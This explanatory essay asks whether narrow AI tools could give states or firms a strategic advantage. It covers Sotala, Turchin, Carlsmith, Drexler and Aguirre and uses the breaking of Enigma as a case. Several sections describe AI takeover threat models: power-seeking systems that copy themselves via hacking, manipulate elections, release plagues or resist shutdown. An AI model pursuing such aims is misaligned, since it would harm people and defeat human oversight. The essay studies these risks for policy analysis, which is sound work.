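# The strategic significance of narrow AI tools short of general superintelligence

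## What counts as narrow AI, and what is being asked

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI built and trained for one task or field and of little use outside it. Examples include programs that rank advertisements, chess engines, systems that predict the shapes of proteins, and the software in driverless cars. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, writes of "deliberately constrained tasks" and gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. At the far end of the scale are two kinds of AI that nobody has yet built: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them.

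General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, lie in between. In late 2026 the strongest of them write and debug software with little supervision, find security flaws better than most experts and can do parts of a specialist scientist's work. Their abilities remain uneven, and AGI in the full sense does not yet exist.

A narrow AI system can be powerful. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) gives the example of a top chess program, which makes moves no person could foresee but will predictably do nothing except play chess. Its developers would have to retrain it for any other job. Aguirre also holds that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, engineers could devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. This is a large claim, and it covers only tasks with a clear score, which much of business and war lacks. Narrow systems can also take much less computation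 to train than general ones. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's 3D structure from its amino acid sequence, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre treats AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. AlphaFold is extremely competent, but only at one task, and it does nothing until a researcher submits a sequence. A driverless car is, in Aguirre's words, "narrow and autonomous". A chat model that only answers questions is general and fairly competent, but its user has to take any action.

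Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score two of these properties on scales from 1 to 5. Autonomy runs from a single automated task under direct oversight (1) to all tasks with no oversight (5). Generality runs from one task, such as a single game (1), to every cognitive task that people do (5). They score the complexity of a system's goals instead of its intelligence, and they add a measure called efficacy, or how far the system can change its surroundings. They rate efficacy higher in the physical world than in a simulation.

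| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and the two chat models are old. Still, the Waymo car is less general than either chat model but has more effect on the world than both, because it moves through traffic and its mistakes cannot be undone. This suggests that how much a system can do should be assessed separately from how much its actions matter. AlphaFold is not in the table, but by the same criteria it would score near the bottom for autonomy and generality, and it affects the world only through the biologists who use its predictions.

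Driving also shows that a narrow task can require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that a fairly small system can drive fairly reliably, but that driving reliably enough for the road requires extensive understanding of the world.

### General models in a single role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's profile can change a good deal once developers give it tools, memory or a new setting. A general model with one important use is therefore easy to mistake for a narrow system.

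The standard case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) announced in April as a "general-purpose" model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company gave access only to selected partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own code first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, without any training on security tasks.

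Mythos Preview is a role-limited general model, meaning a general-purpose model that matters in a given case because of one capability or one permitted use. Anthropic got the model's security skill by building a frontier general model, so it is poor evidence that narrow AI matters in its own right, even though it may look like a specialist tool to a partner company.

The division between specialist and general models used to be clearer in protein science. Specialist models read the sequences, and language models trained on text were expected to do this badly. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested whether this still holds in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*. They gave general models from Anthropic and Google an amino-acid sequence and a question, without any tools.

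One of their tests used enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme depends on a few particular amino acids, and changing one of them will often stop the enzyme working even though it still looks like a member of its family. A model that only recognises the family will miss the change. Mungall and Joachimiak made 58 sequences with a change at one of these critical positions, and 58 decoys with the same type of change at a position of no known importance. Claude Fable 5.2 classified all 58 decoys as active, but only 3 of the 58 altered enzymes. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model run at a low effort setting, classified 50 of the decoys and 45 of the altered enzymes as active, so it hardly distinguished the two groups.

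This does not show that Fable 5.2 can replace specialist software. Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold or any other dedicated system on the same proteins, and they did not measure whether the altered enzymes had stopped working. The models' errors were also worded as confidently as their correct answers. An earlier benchmark that they cite did compare thirteen general models with specialist predictors at ranking protein variants. The best of the general models beat most predictors that work from sequence alone but scored below the leading specialist.

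Developers are also blurring the line by giving general models specialist abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected the general language model Qwen to a ready-made component that outputs protein structures. Their protein training cut the model's accuracy on a set of general test questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, so in this case specialising reduced its general ability. In other cases, the general model operates a separate specialist one. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes coding agents that run biological design tools to carry out a researcher's high-level directions. In such a pairing, the narrow system may do the hard scientific step while the general model decides when to use it.

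So the label "narrow" has to depend on how developers trained a system and what other jobs it could do. Fable 5.2, unlike AlphaFold, would be of some use in contract law.

### Tools and agents

A narrow AI system may or may not act on its own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished systems that act from tools, which return information and leave the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

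Karnofsky writes out the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well. Because only the last step differs, programmers can often run the same software in either form. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

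Whether a system is narrow or general is a separate question from whether it is a tool or an agent. Google Maps is a narrow tool, and a Waymo car is a narrow agent. A chat model that only answers questions is a general tool, and it becomes a general agent when its user lets it run code or spend money.

All this assumes that the person actually makes the decision. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people ask for directions in order to follow them, so route software can shift traffic across a whole city without driving any of the cars. Similarly, if an official approves every recommendation a system makes, the system is formally a tool, but its output is in effect the decision.

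### Degrees of advantage

A product can be profitable without giving its owner a strategic advantage, and strategic advantages differ in size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the largest a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala (2018) quotes the definition in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*: advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". The holder could also be a state or company that uses AI to impose its will on all rivals. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have secured world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

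Sotala coined a second term, "major strategic advantage," for that lower bar. It means an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, defined as ten million deaths or more. The term can easily be extended to a lead that brings great influence without dominance over everyone else. Such an advantage does not require superhuman ability. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war. That person would have a major advantage but not a decisive one, as long as other nuclear powers could strike back.

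### What "concentration" means

People use "concentration" to mean market share, dependence on a supplier, or political power, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

Market share measures only sales. A firm might sell most of the world's translation software and still have little power over anyone, if its customers could switch to a competitor in an afternoon.

Dependence concerns what happens when a supplier refuses to provide something. Aguirre gives the example of ASML, the only firm that makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips. Such a supplier is a chokepoint, and so is a permission that many users need and someone can withhold, such as access to Mythos Preview. Supply is concentrated when few suppliers provide a tool and users cannot easily switch.

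Concentration of power is a political condition in which a few people can impose their decisions on many others without effective checks. It does not require a market, since a government that builds its own face-recognition system for its police may gain a great deal of power over its citizens without selling the system to anyone. Customers can also depend on a supplier without giving it this kind of power, because courts, regulators or a large buyer may restrain it.

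### Value and control

The first question about narrow systems is whether they create large economic or strategic gains without AGI. The second is whether control over who can get them or how they are used becomes a main source of concentrated power. These questions need separate answers, because narrow systems could create large gains even if control over them is not a main source of concentrated power.

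Protein prediction shows why that would be a mistake. In May the research organisation Biohub (2026) released open models that predict protein structures and design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Biohub reports that the binders worked in laboratory experiments. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes the structure model, ESMFold2, as fully open source, with many open and proprietary rivals. A drug company could make a great deal of money with ESMFold2, and Biohub could do little to stop it or to favour a competitor.

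The reverse can happen too. A welfare office might replace its clerks with a fraud-scoring program that is barely better than they were, under a law that forbids any payment without a score. The program would create almost no wealth, but whoever set the passing score would decide who gets paid.

Withholding a tool does not guarantee control either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Anthropic's restricted model on several tests of hacking skill. If those tests are a fair guide, Anthropic's power over a would-be user is limited to its model's advantage over the best alternative available to that user, which may be worth far less than the model itself.

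Four writers disagree about these questions. Sotala argues that one strong enough capability, in cyberwarfare for instance, could be as dangerous as superintelligence, although the argument concerns general systems and needs a further step to apply to narrow ones. Aguirre wants governments to stop short of AGI, and holds that powerful tools can supply almost everything people hope to gain from it. Gwern expects agents to overtake tools, because a person who must approve each step slows the work and the freedom to act helps a system learn. Horowitz likens AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and argues that who gains depends more on adoption than on invention, so early leads should be hard to keep wherever military uses grow out of commercial technology. The four differ on whether strength in one field can make up for weakness elsewhere, and on whether tools can compete with agents.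 They also differ on diffusion, the speed at which others can copy a system and put it to use, and on how much of the advantage comes from complementary assets such as data, laboratories, weapons and customers, without which the software does little.

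## The case that one strong capability can be decisive

People fear superintelligence because they assume it would have every ability needed to take over the world. Sotala considers an AI with only those abilities. It would not count as a superintelligence, because people would still beat it at many tasks, but it would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities and discusses three: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. A system only has to lead in the abilities a takeover requires, which answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no system will lead in all of them.

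Sotala mostly has in mind a general AI with its own goals, but he adds in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. Eric Drexler, a researcher quoted on the wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff*, expects AI that is "potentially decisive when employed by some group of ingenious, well-resourced human actors" to arrive before high-level AI. Narrow tools fit Drexler's version better because their owners supply the goals and plans.

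### When attack beats defence

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala writes that for an AI to have a decisive advantage, its level in some offensive capability must exceed humanity's defences against it. A system's score on a test of skill is therefore not enough to determine whether it is dangerous. A program that designs viruses is more dangerous if producing a vaccine takes a year than if it takes a month, and less dangerous if vaccine makers have the same program.

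Sotala thinks a small advantage might be enough, since attack is often easier than defence. He cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers adopt new technology sooner than police forces, and that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. Schneier also observes that society usually wins anyway, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring it down. Sotala's argument therefore depends on AI increasing the damage that one successful attack can do.

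Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than the world is at biological defence, and moderately skilled in logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned sites. Sotala explains that the AI needs more than one capability because it would gain nothing by killing people if it depended on power stations they ran. He also notes that states avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could easily spread back to them, a worry that an AI without a body might not share. So a narrow tool for designing pathogens could help a government cause a catastrophe, but would be much less useful for ruling people.

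A major strategic advantage, the lower of Sotala's two thresholds, avoids most of these difficulties because the attacker needs only one attack to succeed and does not have to win, rebuild or even survive. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make the next one harder to prevent. This is the best-supported part of the case for single capabilities, but it covers only the ability to cause harm. Someone who can kill ten million people with a virus may be able to extort concessions, but cannot use the virus to govern.

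### An AI that does not improve itself

In the standard account of an AI takeover, an AI that programs better than people builds a better AI, which builds a better one still, until one is strong enough to overpower humanity. *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017) describes two conditions under which an AI could gain a decisive advantage without this process. The first is that AI turns out to be better at taking over the world than at programming AI. It might spot a weakness that people would never think of, or, if it could get the resources, use its skill in another kind of engineering to build machines that outcompete people. The second is that an AI could build a more capable successor but holds back because it could not make the successor share its preferences.

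AlexMennen found the first condition plausible partly because AI in 2017 was bad at programming AI. General models have since become capable programmers, so the argument is now weaker for them, but it still applies to narrow systems. A codebreaking machine, for example, cannot design its successor, so any advantage it brings must come without self-improvement.

AlexMennen expects such an AI to have a smaller advantage over people, so it would be more likely to fail if it attempted a takeover, and containing it would be more worthwhile. It would also gain ground more slowly, so several AIs might overtake humanity without overtaking one another. The commenter Yosarian2 adds that if progress stalled at about human level, developers would sell many such AIs worldwide for different purposes. Either outcome would make it less likely that one owner ends up in control.

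### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the researcher Alexey Turchin works out how a state might use narrow AI to dominate the world. He starts from the premise that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence and no authority can stop everyone from trying. He therefore looks for an AI that could find and stop forbidden research everywhere but would be too limited to become a threat itself. Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI nanny" for this job, but it would be superintelligent, and so just as hard to control as the systems it was supposed to prevent.

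Turchin considers several kinds of narrow system:

- **Data-driven surveillance.** These systems get their power from large amounts of data rather than clever reasoning. His model is Palantir's software, which searches databases about people for hidden connections. A state might also build simulations of the world to predict what people will do.
- **Codebreaking.** A state that could read all its rivals' messages while keeping its own secret might, he thinks, be able to win a world war.
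- **Planning.** A program like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go, might plan a war if someone could turn the war into a game.
- **Engineering and robotics.** Narrow systems might design better weapons or control swarms of drones.

He also includes software that helps groups of people think together. He thinks no single item on the list is enough for a decisive advantage, which would probably require a large project to combine several of these systems. He concedes that most of what he describes would bring only a major advantage. His paper is therefore weaker support for the idea that one capability can be decisive than the phrase "strategic advantage via narrow AI" in its subtitle might suggest.

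Turchin thinks the most likely holder of such a capability is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, and he names the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government. He estimates that the NSA has around 40,000 staff and a budget of around $10 billion. Such a service already has sensors, secret data, computers, mathematicians and money, and its government has nuclear weapons. It can also read everything that academics and companies publish without publishing anything in return, so he concludes that it would always be ahead of public knowledge.

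That conclusion is doubtful for AI, since Mythos Preview came from a private company. An agency may secretly have something better, but this part of Turchin's argument is very hard to test, since he himself says it is useless to search open sources for the most serious projects. His point about the agencies' other assets does not depend on that conclusion, because they could combine a bought or copied system with sensors and weapons that no company has.

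The plan then has four steps. First, the state gains an advantage and knows it has one. Second, it uses the advantage to take over the world. Third, it sets up "AI police" to monitor every research centre that could build dangerous AI, using software to look for early signs of such work, as police in New Orleans used Palantir to pick out likely criminals. Fourth, it bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along some safe path. Turchin does not recommend the plan, which he calls dangerous and potentially immoral because it amounts to war against the whole world. He would prefer countries to cooperate through the United Nations.

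Surveillance systems suit the plan best because the state could use them directly to police AI development. A system that won a nuclear war would be useless for watching laboratories, so the victor would quickly have to invent another way to watch them.

Turchin grants two limits that make the plan much harder. He expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year, and in that time the state would have to conquer or coerce its rivals and build a permanent worldwide police force. The state might also have an advantage without knowing it, because rivals can hide or exaggerate their strength. In 1947 the Soviet Union claimed that the secret of the atomic bomb no longer existed, which left the United States unsure how far ahead it was. Turchin warns that a state that overestimates its lead could start a world war by attempting a takeover. Even a successful takeover could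 produce a corrupt or totalitarian world government, and he thinks its leaders would more likely pursue nationalist aims than AI safety.

### A planner for nuclear war

Turchin gives a simpler example in a comment on *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), a post by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that a project could gain such an advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake, but Turchin's example does not depend on that argument.

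Turchin considers a narrow AI system that chooses targets and plans strategy for a nuclear war. Many companies could build one, but only a state with a large arsenal could use it, which he takes to mean the United States, Russia or China. He supposes that the system adds 1,000 points to its owner's strength on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. On that scale, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 1,000-point lead gives an expected score of 0.997. The first of the three states to get the system would have a temporary decisive advantage.

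In this example, power comes from combining the planner with something scarce. If many firms can supply the planner, none of them can demand much for it, and the gains go to whoever has the arsenal. Turchin lists other assets that could play the same role, including large training datasets, surveillance networks, unused computing power, teams of scientists and drone factories. A company with the best planner and no missiles would have three possible buyers, but it could have real bargaining power over them only if it were the only seller.

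The Elo figure makes nuclear war look more winnable than it is. If a rival has 200 warheads and the planner gives a first strike a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. That leaves an 87% chance that at least one survives to hit back. Schneier's rule about attackers is reversed here, because the attacker has to succeed against every warhead. Turchin himself calls this a toy example and thinks the first state to get the planner would be unlikely to risk a first strike.

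Someone would also have to model the war as a game. Chess has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, but there is no record of nuclear wars to learn from. In a comment on AlexMennen's post, dogiv objected that AI was good at well-defined strategy games but bad at accounting for real-world constraints. Another commenter, ChristianKl, cited the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's view that computers had outperformed people for twenty years at finding the best move in a political conflict, once people had built the model. Turchin replied that automating even part of the model-building would therefore give an advantage in business, politics and war. General models may now be able to do some of that work, in which case much of the narrow planner's strength would come from a general system.

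### Specialised systems that plan for themselves

Turchin's systems serve a state, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that seek power for themselves, and argues that they do not have to be general to be dangerous. The systems he considers outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would allow them to do. This definition deliberately requires less ability than AGI. A system that excelled only at hacking could copy itself onto computers everywhere, one that excelled at science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could change the result of an election.

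Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that specialisation may help. A system that was superb at one kind of medical research but could not hack, persuade, invest or plan a war would be about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous. People could predict and correct its behaviour more easily. It would also have more trouble gaining and keeping power, and so more reason to cooperate. Specialised products can often be made better at their jobs, too. The torch and camera in an iPhone are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device is convenient, and Carlsmith expects similar pressures towards general AI. He also warns that many specialised systems working closely together could behave like one general agent.

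The dangerous specialized systems Carlsmith describes are less narrow than they sound. To plan a bid for power, a hacking system would need a model of people, institutions and its own situation. AlphaGo models only a Go board, and Carlsmith doubts that driverless cars model enough of the world either. His warning applies best to agents with one outstanding skill and broad knowledge. With AlphaFold or a codebreaking machine, any ambition for power has to come from the owner.

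### What breaking Enigma achieved

Turchin's main historical example is the breaking of Enigma, the machine that the German armed forces used to encipher radio messages in the Second World War. An operator chose the machine's settings, and codebreakers had to find them to read the message. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, Deutsch puts the number of possible variations of one version at six sextillion, or 6 followed by 21 zeros. Polish codebreakers devised a machine called the Bomb to search for the settings, and the British at Bletchley Park later developed their own, the Bombe. The Bombe was hardly AI in the modern sense, but it was built for one task and could do only that, so it is a fair test of what a narrow system can do.

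By 1937 the Poles could for a time read three-quarters of all Enigma messages. In 1938 the Germans changed Enigma, and the Bomb, the Poles' codebreaking machine, stopped working. It was still out of action when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Deutsch thinks a working Bomb might have made the outcome less one-sided, but not that it would have saved the country.

Britain had more time and a navy, and its results in the Atlantic are the best evidence for Turchin's view. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) compares months in which Bletchley could read German naval messages with months in which it could not. "Ultra" was the codename for the intelligence the codebreakers produced, and Hinsley worked at Bletchley before becoming a historian of British intelligence. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley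 broke naval Enigma at the start of June, and the navy began to steer convoys away from the submarines. Losses averaged 120,000 tons a month over the rest of the year, although more U-boats were at sea. Hinsley reports an estimate that rerouting the convoys saved about 350 ships. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1942, they used a new key that Bletchley had not broken, and losses rose steeply. They fell again after Bletchley broke the key in December.

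British escorts were weak in 1941, so for a while reading German messages made up for a lack of ships and aircraft. This stopped being enough in March 1943, when there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies then defeated the submarines with long-range aircraft, better radar, direction finding and groups of escort carriers. Ultra helped them use these more effectively.

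The same thing happened on land. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German plan of attack and still lost the island, though they inflicted very heavy losses on the Germans. Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at Alamein in 1942 than Britain's superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. He thinks it mattered most a few months earlier, during the retreat into Egypt, and agrees with the British commander Claude Auchinleck that without it Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo".

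The Bombe was also only one part of the codebreaking. In May 1941, Deutsch writes, the British captured a German weather ship and a submarine, and with them code books, an intact Enigma and schedules of its daily settings. For about two months they read the German navy's messages using the captured settings rather than the Bombe, and in that time U-boats attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys.

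Deutsch divides the rest of the work into three stages: intercepting the messages, finding the settings for dozens of separate codes, and deciding what a message meant and who should see it. A failure at any stage could make the others useless. The codebreakers did not find the setting for a message from 26 October 1939 until 17 January 1940, nearly twelve weeks later. During the fighting in Norway and France in 1940 they produced many decrypts, but Hinsley says the British could make no practical use of them because they lacked secure procedures and expertise for passing them on. Two years later, commanders in the Middle East were receiving more timely intelligence than any other force had in a land campaign during the war, but they took so long to learn to handle it that they lost Tobruk first.

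By the end of the war, Bletchley employed about 10,000 people, most of them women, and Grey's *Decoding Organization* treats the way they worked together as a key part of breaking Enigma. A speaker in PBS's *Breaking Enigma* contrasts this with Germany, where agencies competed for political prestige and could not centralise the work. The credit can't be divided exactly between the codebreaking methods and the organisation. Without a way of finding the Enigma settings, there would have been little to organise, but in 1940 the codebreaking worked and the decrypts still changed almost nothing.

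Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Hinsley believes the Allies would have won without Ultra and rejects the claim that it won the war alone. Grey cites Hinsley's suggestion that it shortened the war by two to four years, while the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives his personal estimate as one to two years. Hinsley called such "what if" history difficult, even dubious. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, told the BBC that the public overrates Bletchley (*Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, 2020). He accepts that it hastened victory, though not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed, and told CNN that "you have to have force" in an interview MyJoyOnline also carried.

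Turchin also argues from Enigma that codebreaking gives a state an advantage it can be sure of. He says the British could tell they were ahead because the Germans would have adopted harder codes if they had been able to break codes as well as the British could. The history does not support this. The Germans made Enigma harder more than once. They were also ahead in codebreaking early in the war, according to Ferris, and in the first half of 1942 they were reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel. Deutsch describes the contest in the Atlantic as close to equal until the spring of 1943. Turchin also says that a state may have to demonstrate what it can do before it can use such a lead to make a rival surrender, but a rival that learns someone is reading its messages can change its codes.

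## The case for building powerful tools in place of general AI

Carlsmith's example of a medical research system that could help cure cancer but could not plan a war suggests a policy of building specialised systems instead of general agents. If specialised systems can do most of what people want from AI, nobody has to take the risk of building a general agent. Two writers have developed this idea at length. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even superhuman AI can take the form of many separate services. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to rule out general agents.

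### AI as a collection of services

Most earlier studies of superintelligence pictured a single artificial mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler starts from how people make and use AI. Developers do research that produces systems, and the systems carry out tasks for users, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. He calls these tasks services, and he calls the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services, a range of services that together approach superhuman ability at every task people want done.

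A collection of narrow programs can't help with a job that none of them does. Drexler's solution is to include a service that develops new services. A hospital that wanted software to read a new kind of scan would order it from this development service, in which some systems prepare training data, others propose designs, and others train and test the results. None of these systems needs a goal beyond its own step. The collection is generally intelligent because it can produce whatever ability it lacks, although no single system in it is generally intelligent.

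AI research also consists of tasks that developers can automate one at a time. Drexler therefore expects AI to speed up its own development, perhaps dramatically, without any system that rewrites itself. He expects agents to be only one of many kinds of AI product.

Much of his confidence about safety rests on a difference between software and people. People gain skill and experience together as they work, whereas developers can train a system first, then release a fixed copy and limit the information it receives and the resources it can use. A superhuman translation system might contain a huge amount of knowledge about the world, but its task would end once it produced the translated text.

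Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value" because people receive an agent's benefits as services, and separate services could provide the same benefits with more chances to check the work. He also expects competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Aguirre and Gwern expect the opposite. If Gwern is right that agents outcompete tools, this part of Drexler's case fails.

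### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Drexler reviewed the report in 2023. He thought its broad model fitted events quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined a specialised system for each service, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers still used extra training and instructions to adapt it to particular jobs, which made it cheaper and more reliable for those jobs. Drexler took this to show that a general ability can support a focused role.

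This saves the services model but weakens it as a case for narrow AI. The services he described in 2019 came mostly from systems that could do nothing else. Many of those he described in 2023 came from general models kept in a limited role by instructions, extra training or withheld permissions. A user can get around an instruction much more easily than a lack of ability.

Drexler also conceded that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Someone can prompt a language model to act as an agent with almost any aim, including world conquest. He had never claimed that dangerous agents were impossible, and in 2023 he wrote that even in a world of AI services, someone could produce a dangerous superintelligent agent "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He also thought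 developers would probably build general agents, though he knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer. He attributed their appeal partly to inertia and bragging rights.

Drexler argues that people do not need general agents, but he forecasts that they will probably get them anyway. In 2019 he took some comfort from the likelihood that such agents would appear in a world that already had superhuman services, some of which could help contain them. That order now looks doubtful, because by 2026 general agents were in wide use but a comprehensive set of superhuman services was not.

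### What Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best people. He calls this closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of the three properties. His examples in *Chapter 9* of Keep The Future Human are a program that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and would need careful management. He calls everything short of the full combination "Tool AI". This category is wider than Karnofsky's tools because it includes the bidding program, which acts without human approval.

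He proposes four measures:

1. Governments would require developers to measure and report the computation they use to train and run large models.
2. Hard caps would limit both amounts, so that no system becomes too powerful or runs too fast. Laws would set the caps, and security features built into AI chips would help to enforce them.
3. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm it caused even if the developer had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from this rule.
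4. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone built them, while specialised systems would face lighter rules.

Aguirre wants the guarantees to resemble those in other safety-critical fields. An engineer would give a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes programmers will be able to prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can always switch a system off, but he calls this aim very ambitious. When he wrote, programmers could produce such proofs only for short programs and simple properties.

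Aguirre thinks people can probably manage Tool AI as long as it stays about as capable as the best systems of early 2025, when he was writing. Developers have since moved well past that level. In a January 2026 talk, he pointed to models such as Claude that could already write and improve their own code. Governments that adopted his plan now would have to accept systems stronger than the ones he judged manageable, or withdraw models that many people use every day.

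### "A Better Path for AI"

The January talk was part of a meeting in New Orleans that produced Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its signatories want to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The text in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* would also ban systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist being shut down. The backers listed on the declaration's website include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

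In May, Aguirre followed the declaration with a series of essays called "A Better Path for AI". He discusses it in Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode about four races to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their work, and build superintelligence. He argues that these races concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives, and that developers should instead build tools for particular purposes. Donline (2026), the blog of one of the declaration's signatories, describes the main proposals: rules on responsibility that would give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents, safety checks that tighten as capability and risk rise, and controls on computation that block superintelligence while leaving other AI development open.

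The rules on responsibility develop the liability measure from 2025. California has already taken a smaller step with AB 316, which, as *Acting with AI* (2026) explains, stops a defendant from escaping blame simply because its AI system acted autonomously. Aguirre goes further and wants autonomy to increase a company's liability.

The race for attention fits less easily into Aguirre's scheme, because the software that ranks posts in a social media feed is often narrow and would remain legal if governments banned AGI. Aguirre accepts this and lists manipulation and addictive feeds among the risks of Tool AI.

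### What tools are supposed to deliver

Aguirre says people could give up AGI and "lose surprisingly little". The world already has nuclear physicists, so physics does not need an artificial one. Better tools would speed up medicine, and he thinks biologists, chemists and medical researchers would use them "to enormous gain". He expects companies to invest in smaller, more varied and more specialised models, with at least as much room for start-ups as there is now. He still thinks AI would displace a great many workers over years, though it would replace fewer jobs outright than AGI would, and he expects governments to need something like a basic income.

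He admits that cures for some diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this a real drawback, but argues that waiting is reversible. If AGI has benefits that tools cannot match, people can still get them once someone knows how to build it safely, while a catastrophe might be permanent. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for a patient who will die before the cure arrives. Also, if a shortage of experts rather than of good instruments is holding research back, a million artificial scientists would add something that better tools for existing scientists could not fully replace.

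The economist Daron Acemoglu supports a similar policy, though he thinks AI can do much less. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He thinks human and machine intelligence are so different that they work best together. In his view, a good product for schools would predict which students will struggle and leave the teaching to the teacher.

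Acemoglu blames four things for companies not already building such tools: the large technology firms' existing business of selling software and advertising, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, an ideological attachment to AGI, and technology leaders who underrate human skill. He would tax labour and capital at the same rate, tax digital advertising and subsidise demonstration projects. His explanation is plausible, but companies may also be building agents because customers want the whole job done for them.

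### Putting the tools back together

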